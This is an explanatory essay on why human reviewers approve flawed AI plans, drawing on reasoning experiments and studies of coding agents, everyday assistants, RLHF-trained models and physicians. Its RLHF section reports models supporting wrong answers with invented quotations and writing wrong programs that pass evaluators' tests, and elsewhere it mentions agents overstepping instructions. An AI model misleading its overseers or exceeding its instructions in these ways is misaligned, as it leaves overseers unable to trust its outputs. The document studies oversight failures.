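# Why human overseers confirm AI-proposed plans instead of finding their flaws

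## Rules, counterexamples and two classic reasoning tasks

Human review is one of the main safeguards on AI systems that act for people or advise them. The system writes a plan, a constraint on its own behaviour or an argument for a decision, and a person, called the reviewer, must accept, reject or correct this proposal before anyone uses it. Reviewers often approve proposals that contain a flaw, meaning a feature that can make the proposal fail its purpose even though it looks acceptable.

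Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a closely related problem by asking people to test simple rules and observing what evidence they look for. This work produced four rival explanations. People may have no reason to object, they may check only what the text mentions, they may find it hard to imagine a case that breaks the rule, or they may reasonably judge that checking isn't worth the effort. All four draw on a few ideas about rules and on two old experiments.

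### Plans, constraints and arguments as if-then claims

A plan is a series of steps towards a goal, such as deleting every log file older than ninety days to free disk space. A constraint is a rule on behaviour, such as an AI system's promise never to do one thing without first doing another. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, for example that an update is safe to release because every automated test passed.

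Each of these carries a conditional rule, a statement of the form "if p, then q". If someone carries out the steps, then the goal comes about and nothing else breaks. If the reasons are true, then so is the conclusion. A counterexample is a case of p without q. For the disk-space plan it might be a ninety-one-day-old file that a fraud investigator still needs, and for the argument an update that passes every test and breaks a feature no test covers. One such case is enough, because the claim covers all cases, and a thousand files that nobody misses do nothing to bring back the one that somebody does. (A plan that promises only to work most of the time can survive a counterexample, though its reviewer would still want to know.)

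A company might place this constraint on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself: "if the agent changes the payments database, then it first makes a backup". A reviewer wants to know whether the agent kept to it in four sessions. Each session's record is split between two places, so she sees one half and has to request the other. The four entries she can see are *changed*, *only read*, *backup made* and *no backup*. Which missing halves are worth requesting?

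*Changed* is worth looking up, because the other half may turn out to be "no backup", which would mean the agent broke the constraint. *Only read* is not, since the constraint doesn't apply to a session in which the agent altered nothing. Looking up *Backup made* cannot expose a violation, though it is tempting because finding that the agent changed the database would fit the constraint and feel like evidence for it. Finding that the agent only read the database would fit too, because an unnecessary backup violates nothing. *No backup* is worth looking up, because the agent may have changed the database, which would be p without q.

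So she needs *changed* and *no backup*. Checks like these two, which could turn up a counterexample, are falsifying tests.

### The selection task

The log puzzle is a disguised version of the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. *The Abstract Selection Task* (Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder, 2007) describes the usual form. Participants learn that every card in a set has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They see four cards, showing for instance A, B, 3 and 4, and a rule such as "if a card's letter is A, then its number is 3." They must pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The right answer is A and 4. A 4 with an A behind it would break the rule, but no letter behind the 3 could.

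Most people get this wrong, and they get it wrong in the same few ways. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 104 experiments with abstract rules, that is, rules about letters and numbers with no everyday meaning. They counted four standard answers:

| Answer | Cards | Same choice in the payments log | Share of standard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | A | *changed* | 36% |
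| p and q | A, 3 | *changed*, *backup made* | 39% |
| p, q and not-q | A, 3, 4 | *changed*, *backup made*, *no backup* | 5% |
| p and not-q (correct) | A, 4 | *changed*, *no backup* | 19% |

Three quarters of these answers leave out the 4. The two most common answers include only items named in the rule, a pattern psychologists call matching bias.

The 19% leaves out everyone who gave an answer not in the table, which covers only four of the sixteen possible answers (counting "none" and "all four"). Single studies, which count everybody, typically find that under 10% answer correctly, according to Klauer and colleagues. Of the 300 people who did the standard task over the internet in their first experiment, 96 chose p alone, 106 chose p and q, 17 turned over all four cards, and 11 were right.

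The difference in counting explains only part of the gap, because those 11 people make up 4% of the whole group and still only 5% of the 217 who gave a standard answer. The rest probably comes from the mix of experiments. Ragni and colleagues included any study that used an "if p, then q" rule and reported the four standard answers. That criterion allows studies whose participants had help, and help makes a difference. In Klauer and colleagues' experiments, 7% of one group and 12% of another answered correctly with hints. The setting may also matter, since two sets of laboratory data in the same paper show 7% and 9% correct without hints. "Under one in ten" is the safer figure for an unaided person facing an abstract rule.

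Researchers agree much less about why. Ragni and colleagues counted at least fifteen theories of the task, a number they called embarrassing. To rule some out, they tested whether people judge each card separately. If they do, the four cards' individual popularity should be enough to predict how varied the answers are. They measured variety with Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the share of participants who gave answer i; it rises as answers become more numerous and more evenly spread. One experiment with 351 participants had an entropy of 2.8 bits. The researchers simulated that experiment 10,000 times, drawing each card independently at its real popularity. The simulations averaged 3.13 bits, and none came out as low as 2.8. The real answers were less varied than separate judgements would make them, so people must be choosing cards at least partly as a set. Klauer and colleagues,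 who favour a different theory, reached the same conclusion after a model with independent choices failed to fit any of their eighteen data sets.

Both sides accept that most people pass over the not-q card, but they disagree about why. Ragni and Johnson-Laird argue that the evidence has ruled out nearly every alternative to their own account, in which people begin with cases that match the rule and only sometimes go on to think about cases that would break it. Kellen and Klauer replied that some of the tests behind this conclusion distinguish between theories less well than Ragni and Johnson-Laird assumed in their meta-analysis, and that the winning model often fails to fit the data. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), a notice of the exchange, reproduces both positions.

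The failure varies with the task and with feedback, so it is not a fixed limit on what people can do. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reproduces the summary of the full meta-analysis of 228 experiments. Some contents, instructions and framings made people more likely to choose potential counterexamples, and people who got feedback over repeated rounds switched to looking for them. People also do far better with rules about what someone may or must do, and the payments constraint is arguably one of those.

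### The 2-4-6 task

In the selection task, participants choose from evidence laid out in front of them. Reviewers usually have to think up their own test cases, and an earlier experiment comes closer to that. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and after each one he told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If it was wrong, he said so, and they carried on until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

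The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". The task is hard because 2, 4, 6 suggests a much narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up in twos", and every set that fits the narrow rule also fits the broad one. One first-year student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. She heard "yes" four times and announced that each number was two more than the last. When told this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that the gaps were equal, then that one always adds the same number. These three proposals are nearly the same idea. She reached the right rule on her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes.

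To rule out "up in twos", a student needs a set that breaks that rule but still gets a "yes", such as 1 17 23. A "no" to 6 4 2 doesn't rule it out, because "up in twos" also excludes that set. A third-year student who succeeded at the first attempt took nine minutes to reach "ascending numbers", trying 2 6 10, 6 4 2, 2 6 8 and 8 54 98 along the way.

Six of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Wason counted each set of numbers as compatible or incompatible with the reasons the participant had given so far. The six who succeeded averaged 1.79 incompatible sets for each compatible one. For the 22 who failed, the ratio was 0.24, and 15 of them tried no incompatible sets. Those who failed also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8.0 for those who succeeded.

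Six people is a small group, and the ratio does not prove that incompatible tests caused the success, since people who keep going for longer have more chances to try something odd. Wason also considered a more charitable explanation for the failures, which was that students who knew number puzzles from intelligence tests may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, leaving nothing to eliminate. Ten of the 22 got the rule right on their second announcement, as soon as they knew their first idea was wrong, which gives this explanation some support. By the end, 21 of the 29 had found the rule. This is only mildly encouraging for reviewers, because the participants had an experimenter to tell them they were wrong. "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", Wason wrote, and someone who approves a flawed plan may not learn of the flaw until the plan fails.

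Many later writers took the experiment as a demonstration of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or weighing evidence so as to favour what one already believes. That reading confuses confirmation bias with positive testing, which means checking cases where one's hypothesis predicts a "yes". The students were making positive tests when they tried more numbers that went up in twos. As Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failing to Falsify*, a positive test can falsify a hypothesis when the true rule is narrower than the hypothesis. If Wason's rule had been "up in twos", a student who believed in "any increasing numbers" could have tried 1 2 9, a positive test, and learned that she was mistaken. Looking up *changed* in the payments log is also a positive test, and it is one of the two lookups that can expose a violation, but positive testing leaves out the other, *no backup*.

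The same study tested eleven language models on a version of the task, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and those that proposed more triples that did not fit it tended to find the hidden rule more often. A reviewer therefore has no guarantee that the system that proposed a plan has already looked for cases where the plan would fail.

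### Finding more flaws and rejecting more plans

The obvious remedy is to make reviewers more suspicious. It is easy to misjudge whether this has worked without knowing both the hit rate (the share of flawed items a reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items she rejects).

Suppose she reviews 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed, and rejects 8 of the flawed ones and 8 of the sound ones. Her manager then warns her that the system makes mistakes. She has no new way of telling sound plans from flawed ones, so she goes back to the 84 plans she approved and rejects half of them at random. She thereby rejects 6 more flawed plans and 36 more sound ones. In the last row of the table, she has instead learned to recognise the flaw.

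| Reviewer | Flawed plans rejected (of 20) | Sound plans rejected (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 8 | 8 | 40% | 10% |
| After the warning | 14 | 44 | 70% | 55% |
| After learning to spot the flaw | 14 | 8 | 70% | 10% |

One in seven of the plans she threw out at random was flawed, the same proportion as in the pile she took them from. The hit rate alone doesn't show this, and would suggest that the warning worked as well as the learning.

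The two rates come from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as an attempt to pick out a signal from noise. Kirby applied it to the selection task in 1994, with a rule-breaking card as the signal, and Oaksford, Chater and Grainger (1999), in *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection*, set out his condition for turning a card over. Carried across to plans, with U for the value of an outcome, it tells a reviewer to reject when

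P(flawed) / P(sound) > [U(sound plan approved) − U(sound plan rejected)] / [U(flawed plan rejected) − U(flawed plan approved)]

The right-hand side is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If a needless rejection wastes one day and a missed flaw wastes twenty, she should reject once the odds of a flaw pass 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%. If a missed flaw would waste a hundred days, the threshold drops to about 1%. She is then right to reject many more plans, but her ability to tell a flawed plan from a sound one has not changed.

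Klauer and colleagues' experiments with hints illustrate the difference. If turning the A or the 4 counts as a hit and turning the B or the 3 as a false alarm, both rates can be calculated from their published frequencies. In the first experiment, the hint was to consider, for each card, what might be on the hidden side and whether it would fit the rule or refute it. Correct answers rose from 4% to 7%, but false alarms rose from 33% to 37% along with hits, which rose from 49% to 52%, and more people turned over every card. Shifts that small could be chance, and they give no sign that people had become more selective. The second experiment added two hints, one of them a warning that the rule does not work in reverse, so a card with a 3 may have any letter behind it. In that experiment, correct answers rose from 4% to 12% and hits from 47% to 53%, while false alarms fell from 31% to 28%.

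## How often people approve flawed AI plans, specifications and arguments

### Constraints on a team of robots

People also overlook counterexamples when they check material much closer to a reviewer's work than letters and numbers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check constraints on a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team won if it reached a flag and carried it home without running into any of the stationary red robots. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. For example, a constraint could require a robot to reach one square within ten moves and never enter another.

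Participants decided whether each constraint guaranteed a win, was impossible to satisfy, or had a counterexample, meaning a plan that obeyed the constraint and still lost. After practicing with feedback, each person judged 30 cases. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer, and the best scorer got a $25 bonus.

Participants averaged 13.6 right answers out of 30, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give 33%, so they had understood something. But half of the constraints were valid, so answering "valid" every time without reading would have scored about 50%.

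Siu and colleagues attribute this to what they call affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a constraint valid whether or not it is. Participants were usually right about valid constraints (d = 0.82) and usually wrong about constraints that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The −1.12 doesn't measure only wrongful approval, because participants who rejected such a constraint by saying that no plan could satisfy it also counted as wrong.

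Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But a winning plan can exist under a bad constraint as well as a valid one, just as a "yes" to 8 10 12 fit several of the rules Wason's students had in mind. The explanation is a guess, since the experiment recorded only participants' answers. Hard notation doesn't seem to be the main problem, because participants were not detectably more accurate when the formula was translated into English, though they preferred the translations.

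Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify and check software. Familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). The experts' mix of answers did not differ reliably from everyone else's, though a moderate difference would be easy to miss with only thirteen people. The experts were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was barely higher for right answers (d = 0.09), so a manager could not have used it to decide which approvals to check again.

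Siu and colleagues found a partial conceptual replication in data that Greenman and colleagues had collected from students and researchers trained in a related logic. Those participants judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, which is easier than judging every possible plan, and they did better overall. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every condition except one, in which the sequence did not satisfy the formula.

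### Commands and plans in a coding agent

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval.

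The 97% alone doesn't show carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. The figure also covers only the requests people saw, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 39% is just as hard to interpret, because a user may reject a sound plan when she prefers another design or when reading it reminds her of something she forgot to ask for. The two percentages show where people push back, but without a count of the flaws in the commands and plans, they don't show how many flaws people catch.

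Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic wanted to replace the permission requests with a classifier, an AI system that checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands, and both let 110 through.

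Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue may explain the drop, but the people who get through more than 50 requests may also be those who approved quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the planted commands at random.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic published it to justify making the classifier the default, and the company sells agents that are more useful when they can run for hours without stopping. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped a database. Their false-alarm rate is also unknown, although an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If the testers rejected about 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which real users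 reject requests of any kind, then they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some degree. In the earlier post, Anthropic also concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. At the time, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

Still, a developer with her own files at stake would have to do nearly four times as well as these testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands. Data from real use provide weak support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

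### Everyday plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both trust in flawed plans and distrust of sound ones. In the study, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. About half of the participants could edit the assistant's plan before it was carried out. Independently of that, half could correct each action during execution. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

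Three of the six plans had flaws. For each plan, the table shows the share of people who distrusted it when they could not edit it, its average quality on a five-point scale with and without editing, and how often the assistant reached a correct result when nobody could correct its individual actions.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Distrusted it | Quality, unedited → edited | Correct result, unedited → edited |
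|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Both trades in one step, so the assistant makes only one | 11–20% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 11–21% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% → 66% |
| TV repair booking | A last step that matches none of the assistant's tools | 3–10% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% → 36% |
| Weekday alarms | None | 3–6% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% → 75% |
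| Return flight | None | 13–16% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% → 92% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 19% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% → 3% |

On average, about 13% of people distrusted a flawed plan and about the same share distrusted a sound one, as would be expected if people distrusted plans at random.

That comparison is too harsh on the participants. The flawed and sound plans belonged to different tasks, and experts rated the plans themselves, while participants answered a question about outcomes. The credit card plan was flawed but still led to a correct result 78% of the time without editing, so trusting it was not foolish. The plan for Japan was sound, but the assistant then nearly always selected the wrong itinerary. The currency plan is the clearest example of misplaced trust, because it never worked without editing, yet at least 80% of people trusted it.

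A minority of participants noticed that the second step of the currency plan needed splitting in two, and fixed it by editing. The onboarding tutorial had taught participants that each main step produces only one action, which was enough to find the flaw. On average, editing worsened every sound plan and also the repair plan. For the alarms, where the original plan was perfect, it cut correct results from 95% to 75%. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The people who could edit found the work more mentally demanding and ended up less confident in the plans, but their trust matched plan quality no better than that of people who could not.

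Stepping in during execution helped when the mistake was visible at that point. Among people with the unedited plan for Japan, correct results rose from 6% to 23% when they could override the assistant's choice of itinerary. On the other tasks, the effect was too small or too inconsistent to be reliable.

He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked. Every plan had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." This explanation fits, but the experiment did not test it because it included no untidy plans for comparison. The financial incentive was also small, at five pence for each high-quality plan and correct result.

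### Answers and programs that persuade

A tidy plan may look convincing by accident, but training can also push a model towards convincing output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, build a reward model that predicts such ratings, and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters mistake plausible answers for right ones, the language model can earn a higher score by making its answers more plausible.

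*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They saw the story, the model's choice and its argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced the output.

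| Task and type of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed the models' accuracy, but with the reward model built for the task, the evaluators' overall error rate on story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had stopped trying. On the story questions, the evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

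Evaluators approved wrong programs partly because their tests missed the errors. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. On the story questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen quotations, and contradicted itself less often than before training.

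An attempt to repeat the training has since cast doubt on part of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so the model being trained could learn only to sound right. When they restored the stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

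They reran only one of the three settings, the story questions with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluations. The missing stories also may not fully explain the original effect. When they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. For the programs, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

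The replication therefore undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, or at least the reported size of the effect. But whatever led the models to write those wrong answers and programs, evaluators with time limits, relevant skills and a reason to be accurate approved between 30% and 70% of them.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In some studies, professionals do better in their own field. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, where an AI system proposes a diagnosis and a physician decides whether to adopt it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the others could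 consult a version with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed version scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than believing bad advice. Either way, physicians who had taken the course still did worse when the advice was flawed.

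The researchers supplied the errors in that trial, whereas *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that GPT-4 had made on its own. In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with scans. When GPT-4 offered a wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same one 25–31% of the time if it came with little or no explanation, and 30% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 offered a ranked list of five possibilities with a wrong one at the top, they agreed with that top choice 63–80% of the time.

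The list looks by far the most dangerous format. But GPT-4 erred on different cases in different formats, and on at most seven of the 20 in each, so a few hard cases could account for much of the gap. Step-by-step reasoning had better overall results. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI.

Physicians who agree with a wrong AI suggestion may not have been misled by it, since they might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) provides a rare check on this. Physicians gave the same diagnosis as a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden from them. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than half of the agreement might have happened even if the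 physicians had not seen the suggestion.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

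Other groups relied less on the AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. In an earlier study by Küper and colleagues, which the paper cites as a contrast, 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement. This may be because dermatologists looking at skin images can check the advice against something they know well.

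Feedback doesn't always correct people's mistakes, though Wason's students found the right rule once the experimenter told them they were wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians used an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into high and low sensitivity to a treatment. They treated a series of patients and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, but still had difficulty learning that the classification was wrong.

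### What differs between the cases

People approved many flawed items in all of these settings, which otherwise have little in common. The flawed items ranged from half of what people saw to a single command in a long session.

| Study | What people reviewed | Share flawed | Flawed items approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Logical constraints | Half | Wrong answers outnumbered right ones where a loss was possible |
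| Anthropic, testers | Commands | One per session | 86% |
| He and colleagues | Everyday plans | Half | About 87% trusted |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers and programs | Half or more | 30–47% before RLHF, 48–70% after |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnoses | 20–35% | 25–80% |

Rare flaws may cause some misses, but they can't be the only cause. Half of the everyday plans were flawed, and people trusted those as readily as the testers approved dangerous commands. Nobody had told the participants how many flawed plans to expect. Long runs of requests can't be necessary for misses either, because each participant saw only six everyday plans and the physicians in Pakistan had only six cases. Only Anthropic's study followed people past fifty decisions, so it provides the only evidence that performance declines over a session.

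How hard a flaw is to find depends on what is being reviewed, which these percentages don't show. Anthropic describes its planted command as clearly dangerous, so a tester who read it carefully had little left to work out. Someone checking a capture-the-flag constraint could read every word, find a winning route and still miss the losing one, because the text doesn't mention it. The students who approved nearly half of the wrong programs had spent nine minutes testing, but they used tests that those programs could pass.

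## First view: reviewers scrutinise only what they have a reason to reject

The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues might have written harder tests if they had wanted the programs to fail. According to the motivational view, people can look for counterexamples, and they do so when they dislike or doubt a claim. A reviewer usually has no reason to reject an AI system's plan. She asked for it, wants the task done, and would have more work if she found a flaw. If the view is right, she could quickly find the same flaw in a rival's plan.

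### Wanting an answer and wanting to be right

Wason thought that most people failed the selection task because they tried to verify the rule instead of trying to refute it. This habit needs no motive, since a student has little reason to care whether every A has a 3 behind it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) explained that the term usually refers to people who select evidence without noticing that they are doing so, unlike lawyers, who build one-sided cases on purpose. Some of these people are protecting a belief they want to keep. Others favour a hypothesis they have no stake in, which Nickerson found harder to explain.

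The motivational view concerns people with a stake in the outcome. Kunda (1990) defined motivation broadly, as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, but the view depends on one kind, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. The wish to be right seems to help less. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) report in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that people who stand to win or lose money on the selection task try hard but mostly still fail.

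Some evidence suggests that people can argue against their own views but don't. Nickerson describes a study in which Perkins, Farady and Bushey asked people about controversial issues. Left to themselves, participants mostly gave reasons for their own side, but they could give reasons against it when asked. Perkins, writing later with Tishman and Jay, took this to mean that people lacked motivation, not ability. But the finding would look much the same if opposing reasons hadn't occurred to participants until they were asked for them.

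In 1991, Gilovich described the effect of motive as a difference between two questions. When people welcome a claim, they ask "can I believe this?", and they can find some support for almost anything. When a claim is unwelcome, they ask "must I believe this?", and a single good exception lets them answer no. A developer who needs disk space and is reviewing the plan to delete every log file older than ninety days asks whether she can believe that the old files are expendable. She opens a few, finds nothing of value and approves the plan. The fraud investigator asks whether he must believe it, and looks for a file he still needs.

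### Rules that people wanted to be false

Dawson and colleagues tested whether people do better at the selection task when the rule threatens them. An earlier experiment by George had seemed to show a similar effect. People imagined they were buying a car and tested a rule that buyers of a certain make were always satisfied, or always dissatisfied. In one comparison, 64% chose the not-q card when the rule was unpleasant and 27% when it was pleasant. But the not-q card for the unpleasant rule read "satisfied buyer", and people may have chosen it just because they liked it. Dawson and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same kinds of cards and varied whom the rule threatened.

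In their first study, 44 Cornell University students filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. The questions led nearly everyone to a clearly high or clearly low score. The students then heard that scientists suspected a link between one of these two types and early death. They had to choose two of four cards to test the rule that everyone of that type in a sample of monks and rabbis had died early. Of the 24 students whose own type was in the rule, 11 (46%) chose correctly, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%). Almost everyone picked the p card, so the difference came from the not-q card, which stood for a man who had died late.

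The second study used stereotypes, such as "All women are bad drivers", and let 80 students choose as many cards as they liked. Among those who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 16 of 31 (52%) chose the right cards, compared with 8 of the other 49 (16%). Turning over every card would have counted as wrong, so these students had become more selective as well as more suspicious. Familiarity with the stereotype doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people testing a flattering one about their own group did no better than the rest, although there were only 14 of them.

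Something other than the wish to reject the rule may have helped. A woman who drives well is herself a counterexample to "All women are bad drivers", so she may have thought of the right kind of case regardless of how she felt about the rule. This explanation fits the first study less well, since no student knew how long any of the monks had lived.

The second study was a conceptual replication of the first, but the same team ran both, with 124 students from one university. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* reports less clear results from a variant of the task that used claims about the 2012 American presidential election, such as that the incumbent always wins when unemployment drops. People's political ideology, the winner the claim predicted and whether they did the task before or after the election interacted in complex ways, so disliking a prediction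 did not have one simple effect.

The threats at Cornell were also unusually personal, since they insulted participants or implied that they would die young. A flawed plan for booking a repair doesn't threaten its reviewer in this way. Dawson and colleagues did not expect their participants to do better on a neutral rule afterwards, because wanting one claim to be false had led them to the right card without teaching them a method.

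### Other people's ideas

Reviewers seldom feel threatened by what they review, but it usually comes from someone else, which might be reason enough to doubt it. Cowley and Byrne (2005) tested this with the 2-4-6 task in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*. They told 16 people that a man called Peter believed the rule was "even numbers ascending in twos", and told another 16 that this was their own hypothesis. As in Wason's experiment, the real rule was any ascending numbers.

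People who test numbers that don't fit a hypothesis aren't always trying to refute it. Somebody who thinks the rule is even numbers may try 5 10 15 expecting a "no", which would support her hypothesis. Cowley and Byrne therefore asked participants what answer they expected, and counted the tests where the numbers didn't fit the hypothesis but the participant expected a "yes". These made up 32% of the tests of Peter's hypothesis and 7% of the tests of people's own, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Ten of the 16 people testing Peter's hypothesis eventually abandoned it, compared with four of the 16 testing their own. This difference was statistically reliable, but would not have been if one person in each group had decided differently.

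The experimenter gave people "their own" hypothesis, and most kept it even though they had not thought of it themselves. A reviewer might likewise grow attached to an AI system's plan merely because it is now hers to deal with. But six of the 16 people testing Peter's hypothesis endorsed it although it was wrong, so attributing an idea to someone else does not reliably lead people to scrutinise it.

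Another experiment, with 64 people, gave the highest rate of attempted falsification. One group knew the real rule and had to help Peter find out whether his narrower hypothesis was correct. In that group, 90% of tests were sets that broke Peter's hypothesis and that people expected to get a "yes", compared with 22% in the group that got the same hypothesis without the real rule. People can therefore produce such tests, contrary to what some psychologists had argued. But the people who knew the real rule had a reason to doubt Peter and also knew what a counterexample would look like. A reviewer doesn't know that, so her position is closer to that of the group without the real rule.

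Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, reports the same 32-person experiment, so it is not a replication. It adds a second experiment with 32 students, half of whom were told that an opponent was testing the same hypothesis. In that half, 62% of the sets students tried broke the hypothesis, compared with 21% in the half without an opponent. Their intentions hardly changed, because they expected most of these sets to get a "no", and attempts to falsify the hypothesis with such sets stayed at 8% in both groups. A set like 5 10 15 can still get an unexpected "yes", so an opponent might help even someone who isn't trying to prove herself wrong.

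### Lazy authors and demanding listeners

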